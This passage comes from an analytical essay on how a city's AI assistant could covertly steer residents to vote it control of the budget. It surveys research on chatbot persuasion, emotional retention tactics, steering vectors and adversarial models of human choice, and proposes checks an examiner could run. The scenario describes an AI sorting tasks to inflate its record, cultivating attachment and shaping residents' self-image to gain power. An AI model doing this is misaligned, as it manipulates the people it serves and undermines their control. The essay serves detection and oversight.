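Fisher and colleagues then had another language model classify the conversations. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, with repetition among the most common in each, but they differed significantly in which aspects of the budget they stressed. For instance, the conservative version talked more about security, and the liberal one more about economics. This fits the idea that a change in emphasis can shift a decision, but it does not isolate the effect of emphasis. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so some of the shift may have come from following advice.

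All of these experiments measured opinions soon after exposure, so they don't show whether the effects of a year of such influence would add up or wear off. They also used older systems, and those that used a language model mostly used GPT-3.5 or its contemporaries. None tested a system deliberately trying to win a political argument, which could have a larger effect.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

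Residents' own reports are poor evidence that nobody steered them. In the Cameron and Miliband experiment, only 8.1% of participants who received no warning showed awareness of the bias. That figure is a minimum, because Epstein and colleagues asked only whether anything about the results had bothered people. Epstein and Li found a much higher rate, 38.2%, in their experiment on artificial intelligence. In the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, roughly three-quarters of participants with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

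Noticing the bias did not reliably protect people either. In the budget experiment, 54% of those with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their decisions and everyone else's, though they caution that the sample may have been too small to detect one. In the unwarned search experiment, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not, perhaps because they had read the top results more closely. Because people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, these comparisons cannot establish what effect noticing has.

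The evidence on warnings is more direct but mixed. In the search experiments, a banner saying that the ranking favoured one candidate cut the rise in that candidate's support from 39.0% to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. In the writing experiment, neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards helped.

The contrast may arise because the labelled search results showed people where the other side's pages were, and people clicked on more of the lower-ranked ones. A general warning about a writing assistant gives them nothing else to read. If so, warning residents that the assistant may gain the budget would help them less than giving them a list of the considerations it tends to leave out.

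### Traces an examiner can look for

Checking the assistant's statements won't show what it left out, so the examiner needs a separate list of what it could have mentioned. Before opening the assistant's records, the examiner can use council minutes, local newspapers and campaigners on both sides to list the considerations that bear on the vote and every option proposed. The examiner can then count how often each one appears in the assistant's replies about the budget. If the list has twenty considerations and the assistant regularly raised twelve, the other eight matter most when they all favour the same side.

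The count is more informative when there is a baseline to compare it with. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines an advertiser's influence on a chatbot as P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c). The first term is the probability that the system recommends product x to user u in context c when someone has intervened in how it generates answers, and the second is the same probability without the intervention. In the city, x could be a reply that presents the handover favourably. If such replies make up 70% of answers under the firm's instructions and 45% without them, the instructions account for 25 percentage points. This comparison would miss any steering the model learned in training, because that remains when the instructions are removed. To detect it, the examiner would need to compare the model with an earlier version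 or a different model.

The examiner can also look for steering in how the mix of topics changes over the year. Suppose half of the replies about the budget in January mentioned residents' power to replace whoever runs it, and only 15% did in December. Residents may have asked about that power less often, or the assistant may have become less likely to mention it. To find out which, the examiner can put January's questions to December's version of the assistant. If it still leaves that power out, the change in residents' questions cannot explain the omission.

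The assistant may have given different considerations to people with opposite starting views. Some of this is ordinary helpfulness, since a parent and a shopkeeper care about different parts of a budget. The examiner is looking for different considerations that lead to the same conclusion. For example, the assistant might tell the council's supporters mostly about the council's delays, its critics mostly about the assistant's accuracy, and neither group about the arrangement in which the council keeps the final say. To test for this, the examiner can pose as residents who ask identical questions and differ only in the views they mention.

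All of this depends on records. Epstein and Li point out that search engines generate results on the spot without storing them, so nobody can check after an election what voters saw. The city has the year's conversations, but the examiner also needs the menus, default settings and lists that the app displayed around them, in the order residents saw them.

### The objection that any answer must select

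One could object that these tests would find fault with any assistant, because a reply that mentioned every relevant fact would be useless. Drawing on research into how people form preferences, Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral". The budget researchers' other task, in which participants read up on little-known policies, supports this conclusion. When the policies were ones that liberals tend to support, even the chatbot meant to be neutral moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Selection can also help people. Qiu and Mei note that users with limited attention may benefit from a system that points them to relevant products and credible evidence.

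The objection is right that no selection is neutral, but the examiner only needs to judge whether the selection depends on the resident's question or on the assistant's gain. The examiner can ask the assistant whether the city should give lasting authority over the budget to an accountancy firm that is as competent as the assistant, with the same loss of control. If the assistant mentions the loss of control in this case but leaves it out when it would hold the authority itself, relevance is a poor explanation for the omission. If it leaves this out in both cases, it may be a bad adviser on budgets, but the test gives no reason to think that its own gain explains the omission.

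Giving both sides equal room can reduce the effect of selection without anyone having to establish motives. In the search experiments, only alternating the two sides' pages eliminated the shift. The city could similarly require the assistant to state what residents would lose in control whenever it compares the council's competence with its own. But such a rule gives weak considerations as much room as strong ones, and somebody still has to decide which considerations and options count.

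## Looking for steering through feeling, attachment and repeated choice

Even if the city made its assistant give both sides equal room, a resident might vote for the handover because she had grown fond of the assistant, or because she had let it make so many small decisions that one more felt natural. Fondness is a form of affect, which includes feelings, moods and attachment to a person or system. The small decisions can help create the preference itself, since people often have no settled view on a question until they have to act on it.

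### What a feeling adds to a choice

The resident in the earlier calculations who weighs competence and control equally scores keeping control at 7.0 and handing it over at 6.0. Suppose a year of warm conversations makes handing over feel 1.5 points better, whatever its merits. Its total rises to 7.5 and she now prefers it, although her scores for competence and control and the weights she gives them have not changed.

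Feelings can also change how much she trusts each source. Suppose she has no view of her own on how much control residents would keep after a handover, so she averages the council's answer (3 out of 10) and the assistant's (7), weighting each by how much she trusts it. If she trusts both equally, her estimate is 5, and the two options tie at 7.0. If she trusts the assistant three times as much as the council, her estimate is 6, and handing over leads by 7.5 to 7.0. The assistant's 7 is a judgement, so the investigators would not have counted it as a false statement.

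An assistant could produce such effects through several emotions. It might flatter her by calling her question sharper than anything the councillors asked, make her feel guilty about leaving it without work, or frighten her about next winter's roads. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded which tactics a language model used when it had a list to choose from. In the study, 233 people considered hypothetical dilemmas about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking with one of three versions of an AI agent. The first served the user, the second had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of instruction plus a list of established manipulation strategies. In the emotional dilemmas, the third agent tried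 to induce pleasure in 45.8% of its responses and guilt in only 5.1%.

In those dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, against 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial dilemmas, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative agents. With the neutral agent, it was 35.8% according to the abstract but 28.3% according to the results section. Most people still called the manipulative agents helpful. The added strategies made little difference to how often people switched, so an examiner who searches the firm's instructions for known tactics could miss an agent with only a hidden goal. But participants had nothing at stake, and the agents also gave arguments and sometimes invented facts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of feeling.

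### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners. A user who says goodbye to one has already decided to leave, so an attempt to change their mind is easy to spot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four rounds of messages and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as hinting that the chatbot had more to tell them or claiming that it needed them. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used no such tactics.

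The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the experiment, said goodbye, and received either a plain goodbye or one of the five tactics in reply. After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it had one more thing to say before they left, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The other four tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, had smaller effects.

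Statistical analysis linked the effect of the "one more thing" reply to curiosity, and some of the extra messages after every tactic to anger. It found no role for enjoyment or guilt, although De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt may need a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes. They also read 250 of the conversations that had continued past the farewell. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, often politely.

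Pressure changed how these people behaved for a minute or two, but the experiment gives no reason to think it changed their preferences by making them want the companion more. Such pressure could still matter in the city, where residents vote once, because a plea that appears as someone opens the ballot page only has to work until they have voted.

Complaints would be a poor way to detect it. In another experiment, people judged the "one more thing" reply more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but were no more inclined to give up the app or warn others about it.

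### Liking, wanting and wellbeing

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Neither liking nor wanting guarantees wellbeing. A satisfaction survey mostly measures liking, so it could miss both a growing attachment and a lack of benefit.

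Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured all three. They found a direction in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this "steering vector" to the model's activity made it warmer and more inclined to talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They made five versions of the model, with vector strengths from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with one for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Half the study covered personal and emotional topics and the other half UK policy.

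| Measure (0–100 scales, except wellbeing) | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Liking: how engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Wanting: sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, and faster with warm versions |
| Wanting: intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only before and after |
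| Wellbeing: emotional and social health | No discernible difference | Measured only before and after |

The warm versions lifted people's mood a little right after a conversation, but this benefit also faded. People rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so greater helpfulness does not explain the attachment.

The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some of it may be a reaction to the study's end. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. Kirk and colleagues also classified how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of participants, while 23.0% came to want the AI more and like it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more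 will show this second pattern.

Moderate warmth was more effective than very warm behaviour. Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship both peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5, and people liked the AI less at full strength. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to 0.28. An examiner who looks for gushing messages in the city's records may therefore miss the more moderate warmth that has a greater effect.

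People's reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, depended more on the topic of conversation than on the AI's warmth. Warm versions raised reliance by 2.7 points, while personal conversations raised it by 8.6 points compared with political ones. The gap between personal and political conversations widened during the month. If the city's assistant moved from discussing bus times to discussing residents' worries, the change of topic could affect their reliance more than the assistant's tone.

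In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the warm versions of the AI scored 14.5 points nearer to friend on a scale from tool to friend, and after a month their users were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. The experiment did not test whether attached users would give an AI system authority over anything, and these are its nearest results. A resident who regards the assistant as a friend might plausibly feel that a no vote lets it down, but the experiment cannot show that this happens.

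### Preferences that people build while choosing

Many residents probably have no firm ranking of ways to run a budget, so the assistant could shape their preferences without having to change an existing ranking. Kanwal and Tran draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the view that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the situation supplies. One piece of evidence is that people can give different answers depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A resident might choose the assistant over the council yet name a high price for giving up the council's control, without misreporting either preference.

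*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes the idea that we learn our own preferences much as we learn other people's, by observing what we do and then finding a reason for it. If so, a choice both expresses a preference and gives us evidence of what we want, which we use when making the next choice.

The free-choice experiment is the traditional test of whether choosing something changes how much a person likes it. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, restate Chen and Risen's serious objection to this design. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives new information about what the person already preferred,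 so the ratings could shift this way even if the preference had not changed.

Suppose a resident rates two services 6 each, but if she were asked repeatedly, her ratings would average 6.5 for the first and 5.5 for the second. She will usually choose the first. When she rates them again, her answers will tend towards those averages, and an experimenter will see a one-point gap that the choice seems to have caused, although her preference never changed. Izuma and Murayama complained that researchers were still publishing such studies without dealing with this problem.

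One way around this problem is to use choices that cannot reveal a preference. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people believed they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see consciously, but the options were dummies. People still raised their rating of what they had "chosen", but only if they thought that they, and not a computer, had made the choice.

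This suggests that choosing can change a preference, though the dispute over the older experiments makes it hard to say by how much. Kanwal and Tran read later research as showing that the effect occurs most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Many residents probably have preferences like that about city budgets.

An assistant that asks "Shall I take care of this?" before every task respects the user more than one that simply acts. But if the finding and its condition about ownership carry over, each yes also makes delegation feel more like something the user wants.

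### Defending a choice one never made

People may even give reasons for choices they didn't make. In choice blindness experiments, developed by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose for something else and asks why they chose it. In one experiment, people picked their favourite jam, were secretly given a different one to taste, and explained why they had chosen that one.

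The trick also works on moral opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had written moments before.

During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on contested issues to place them in the other political camp. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, though people were less confident in the altered answers, including those they failed to detect.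 These conflicting results are a good reason not to assume that misleading people about their own opinions will change how they vote.

If a vote is weeks away, it matters how long the effect lasts. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later had to recall their answers. When they had accepted an altered answer, they misremembered it in the direction of the alteration for 68% of statements, but they misreported only 19% of their unaltered answers, so the false answers had evidently entered memory. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims only that this happened "at least momentarily". People can also misremember an answer without any lasting change in what they want.

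The city's assistant keeps the record of what each resident has chosen. If it told a resident that she had approved a plan she had rejected, investigators could catch the lie by checking the log. It could instead remind her of the four tasks she delegated in spring and leave out the six she kept for herself. These reminders would give her a false picture of herself even though each was true, and she might reason from that picture as the participants reasoned from their altered surveys.

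### Training an adversary on a model of human choice

So far the experimenters designed the influence themselves. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had a machine discover it, in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task, until it could predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
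2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to control what this simulated person experienced. The adversary earned a reward when the simulated person did what it was aiming for. It could practise many thousands of times without troubling anyone.
3. They set the finished adversary against new human participants.

In the first task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw whether they had won a small reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not make its target the better choice. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect with equal rewards.

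Simulations showed that the adversary began by rewarding the target square until the person settled on it. Then it placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person missed most of them. If the person began to switch, it briefly increased the target's rewards. The target was no better than the other square, but people had seen more of its rewards.

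The adversary depended on a good model of its opponent. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58.1% against the simulated humans, compared with 76.4% for the one trained on human data. A city assistant with a year of each resident's decisions would have far richer data than 25 rewards and two squares, but a budget vote is also much harder to model.

In a second task, people had to press a key for one symbol and not press it for a rarer one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual, but it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7.

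In the third task, which involved trust, a human investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass any amount to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor passed on, and the trustee decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap, which shows that the same method can also benefit the person being steered.

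In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition using the two-square task to test whether quantitative models of choice could steer people better than general psychological principles. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one entry, which rewarded the target side in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern whenever a person tried the other side.

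All of these experiments steered choices within a game. Dezfouli and colleagues did not ask whether people liked the target square afterwards or would have picked it the next day, so the 70% figure describes only behaviour. Concluding that the steering created a lasting preference requires assuming that people come to want what they have repeatedly chosen, which is still disputed.

### From bus passes to the budget

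If we grant that step, an assistant could lead a resident towards the vote without arguing for it, through a series of tasks that all go well. In January it offers to renew her bus pass. In March it fills in her child's school application, and by June it decides which of the street's complaints to send on first. In September the city gives each household a small sum for neighbourhood projects, and she lets the assistant allocate hers.

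The good outcomes can be real and still mislead her. Suppose she has 100 requests in the year, half easy and half hard, and the assistant and the council are equally competent. Each would succeed with 95% of the easy requests and 65% of the hard ones. If the requests were split between them at random, both would succeed about 80% of the time. But if the assistant keeps the easy requests and refers the hard ones to the council, she will see the assistant succeed 95% of the time and the council 65%. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the sorting. Like the adversary with its two squares, the assistant has controlled which successes she sees.

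By autumn she has said yes about forty times. When a neighbour asks why, she says she is someone who leaves things to the experts, a description the assistant may have suggested to her. She has also spent months teaching it her household's needs, and Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that earlier investment makes people persist even when stopping would be better. When the ballot comes, she has never thought about who should control a city's money, but she knows what sort of person she is, and voting no would seem inconsistent with her earlier answers.

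The trust game suggests a further problem with her evidence, because an adversary that planned to exploit its partner was generous while the partner could still walk away. An honest assistant and a patient dishonest one would both produce a flawless record on small, reversible tasks. The handover resembles the last round of the game, because residents may have no later chance to withdraw their trust.

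This sequence is a conjecture assembled from findings in different settings, and several of those findings are small effects in artificial tasks. People also often refuse large requests after granting small ones. An examiner can use the sequence to decide what to look for, but still has to find evidence that it occurred.

### How this differs from learning by experience

Sensible people come to trust a dentist through many of the same steps. They start with a check-up, it goes well, and later they agree to something bigger.

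One difference is who selects the experience. The treatments a patient needs depend on her teeth, and a bad dentist cannot pass all the difficult ones to a rival. When the party that gains from a resident's trust also decides who handles each task, her experience is no longer a fair sample. She could correct for this if she knew about it, as she could correct a mistaken belief about road repairs.

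The evidence must also be relevant to the question. Forty renewals and forms show that the assistant handles routine work. They are weak evidence of how it would settle a conflict between schools and roads, and no evidence of whether residents could take the budget back. If her confidence in its routine work extends to its control of the budget without any information about the latter, that added confidence comes from habit or self-image.

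Cases in which her values change are harder to judge. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people set out to acquire a value they only partly grasp, as when someone works at learning to enjoy fine cooking. Such a person guides the change herself. Our resident wanted a bus pass and never set out to become someone who delegates. But many ordinary changes are also unplanned. Ammann's other example is becoming a parent, which can alter what people care about in ways they could not foresee, and few would call the result engineered. The absence of a plan is therefore a reason to look at what guided the change, but it doesn't show that the change was engineered.

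### Signs an examiner can observe

Most of the evidence will be in the pattern of requests and replies over the year, because a single warm message or small favour means very little.

- The assistant's response to refusal is the city's nearest equivalent to a companion app's response to a goodbye. The examiner can collect the occasions when residents declined an offer or said that they would ask the council, and see whether the assistant let the matter rest, pleaded, or held out something to keep them talking.
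- Warmth may vary with what is at stake. If the assistant is friendlier to undecided residents than to others with the same question, or turns personal shortly before the budget comes up, good manners do not explain the difference.
- Attachment may grow while enjoyment and usefulness stand still. A monthly survey can ask separately how pleasant the assistant is, how useful it is and how much residents would miss it. Rising scores on the last question alone would match the pattern that Kirk and colleagues found.
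- The assistant may have sorted the work. The examiner can compare its success rate with the council's on requests of equal difficulty. In the invented example, the 30-point gap would vanish.
- Somebody proposed each new delegation. If residents asked for more help, the growth may reflect their needs, but a steady climb from trivial tasks to decisions about money, always on the assistant's suggestion, calls for an explanation.
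- The assistant may tell residents what kind of people they are. Phrases such as "as someone who prefers to delegate" are easy to count, and the examiner can check them against the full log, including the tasks the resident kept for herself.
- Taking a task back may be harder than handing it over. One tap to delegate and six screens to undo it will produce a record of contented delegation whatever residents want.

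Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A firm might route easy requests to the assistant because it handles them cheaply, and a lonely resident may be the one who makes the conversation personal. The examiner can test some of these explanations by giving the assistant requests that differ only in whether they bear on the vote. If it pleads with a resident who is leaving to discuss the budget with a councillor, but cheerfully says goodbye to one who is leaving to discuss a parking permit, cost and loneliness don't explain the difference.

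## Estimating how much influence a far more capable system could have

An assistant could show all of these signs and still have too little influence to explain a rise in support from 40% to 62%. Most experiments measure how strongly people agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, so the examiner first has to convert the city's shift to that scale. Suppose residents' agreement with the handover follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and everyone above 50 votes yes. Average agreement is then about 44 when support is 40%, and about 58 when support is 62%. The assistant would have had to raise the average by about 14 points.

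### What a single conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on a political issue. On average, these participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. A model told to supply facts and evidence had more effect (10.6 points) than one told only to be as persuasive as it could (8.3). The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5.

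The models that persuaded best were often less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to emphasize information. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A lack of false statements in the city's records therefore does not show that the assistant's influence was weak.

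A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with several kinds of human persuader. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
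| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

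Speed and volume explain much of that lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People were bad at noticing false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had made things up.

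These effects faded a great deal. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 project, researchers contacted people again in September, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

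Under the assumptions made for the city, a shift of 12.9 points would raise support from 40% to about 60%, while a shift of 1.9 points would raise it only to 43%. One such conversation with every resident in the week before the vote could therefore account for nearly all of the change, but one in January could not. Investigators would probably have noticed tens of thousands of conversations packed with arguments for the handover. The comparison shows that existing systems could produce a shift of this size for a short time under favorable conditions.

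### Beliefs, actions and values

Whether people agree with a policy depends on both their beliefs about what it would do and their preferences about what should happen. Since these models persuaded people mainly by giving them information, much of the shift in agreement may have been ordinary belief change. The experiments cannot separate changes in belief from changes in preference.

The 2026 experiments do show that AI can affect what people do. In the last one, people talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When people received a new bonus four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect either effect.

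*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, also measured beliefs and actions. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked with a version that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read a set of one-sided cards.

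On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, and more people signed a petition, but donations did not differ significantly. On investments, where the model was most effective, more people also staked a bonus on the strategy they had chosen. On health, the model changed some beliefs but had no significant effect on actions, and the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A figure from one subject or country is therefore a poor guide to another, and none of the three subjects involved a lasting transfer of authority.

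The number of manipulative tactics did not predict success. On public policy, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other model, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. However, the tactics were counted by a language model that was unreliable on borderline cases.

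All of these people were taking part in a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used language models to flag conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, to hand moral judgements to the assistant, or to let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential". Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

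The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because they examined each conversation separately and relied on users to say that something had gone wrong. A person whose values have drifted over a year may not think anything is wrong.

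In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the risky ones, those with moderate or severe potential, received more approval than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users' value judgements or actions had apparently been distorted, partly because the researchers treated regret as one sign of such distortion.

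| Study | Beliefs and attitudes | Actions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points on average; about two-fifths left after a month | No measure | No measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 13 points; 1.9 left after ten months | 21 pence more of a £1 bonus donated | No measure |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Changes in all three subjects | Petitions and investments, but no significant effect in health | No measure |
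| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations | Signs of distorted actions in 0.018% | No signs detected |

The last column is nearly empty. The closest experimental evidence is the study mentioned at the start, where short chatbot conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities. Anyone predicting how a far more capable system could affect people's values therefore has to extrapolate mostly from results about other things.

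### Better prediction and wider search

A more capable system could gain influence by predicting each person better, by searching through more messages, by talking to people for longer, or by reaching them through other people.

Better prediction has added little influence so far. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases nine further facts such as age and party. This raised the effect by an average of 0.43 points. A year of a resident's requests and worries would provide much more information, so larger gains remain possible. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, suggests that a system able to simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation and use the ones that worked. The adversary in the two-square game learned roughly this way, but its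 simulated people made far simpler decisions.

Search means writing many messages and sending the one that should work best. Suppose the effects of possible messages on a resident follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1. The best of n messages then has an expected effect of 2 + e(n) points, where e(n) is the expected largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 messages, e(n) is about 2.5, and for 10,000 it is about 3.9.

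That assumes the system knows exactly how well each message will work. If its predictions are imperfect, the expected result is 2 + r × e(n), where r is the correlation between predicted and actual effects.

| Messages compared | Perfect prediction | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

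Searching 10,000 messages instead of 100 adds only about 1.3 points, even with perfect prediction. A perfect predictor gains as much from searching ten messages as the weaker predictor gains from searching a million. Extra computing power spent on search alone would therefore increase influence slowly.

Experiments with real people also found modest gains. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick the best of 12 or 20 candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points for openly available models with only basic conversational training, and about 0.6 for models that their developers had already refined. The researchers suggest that the refined models' candidates were too alike to offer much choice. In the formula, candidates that are more alike have a smaller standard deviation, which reduces the gain from search.

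An experiment on Reddit combined prediction with search. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users who did not know they were talking to machines. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model chose which to publish. For some replies, the system also inferred the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. In 43% of the 1,532 comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. Jaidka and Ahmed did not measure how persuasive these tactics were, so their paper is evidence that the method has been used outside a laboratory, but not of how well it works.

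This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that messages' effects follow a bell curve, which makes very powerful messages extremely rare. Suppose instead that one message in 10,000 would move a particular resident by 30 points. A search through 10,000 messages would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and if the system could recognise it, the expected result would be about 21 points instead of 5.9. Whether such messages exist matters more than how many messages a system can try. Experiments that measure average effects would hardly reveal them, because a message that strongly affects one person in a thousand barely changes the average. Sharma and colleagues' data include users who adopted elaborate false beliefs, which suggests that a few people can be influenced very strongly, although many of these users built up their beliefs over long exchanges in which they repeatedly asked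 for confirmation.

### Longer exposure and reach through others

Repeated conversations could matter more than search, but how much depends on how fast their effects fade. Suppose the assistant talks with a resident once a month, and each conversation moves her by 2 points. If the effects never faded, she would move 24 points in a year. If 60% of the accumulated effect disappeared every month, she would never be more than about 3.3 points from where she started.

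The follow-ups suggest something in between, where most of an effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If 40% of each shift remains after a month and 14% remains for good, as the two sets of results roughly suggest, twelve conversations would leave her about 5.8 points from her starting view, and 3.4 of those points would last. Weekly conversations would build up the lasting part about four times as fast. This assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the earlier ones and that its effect adds to theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this and leave repeated conversations to future research. Later conversations could have less effect if people tire of the subject or run out of opinions to change, or more effect if people come to trust the assistant more.

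A weak message can have more influence overall than a strong one if it reaches enough people. Moving every resident by 2 points raises the city's average more than moving a tenth of them by 13 points. The same researchers point to evidence that people's exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. The city's assistant already talks to most residents, which no campaigner can do.

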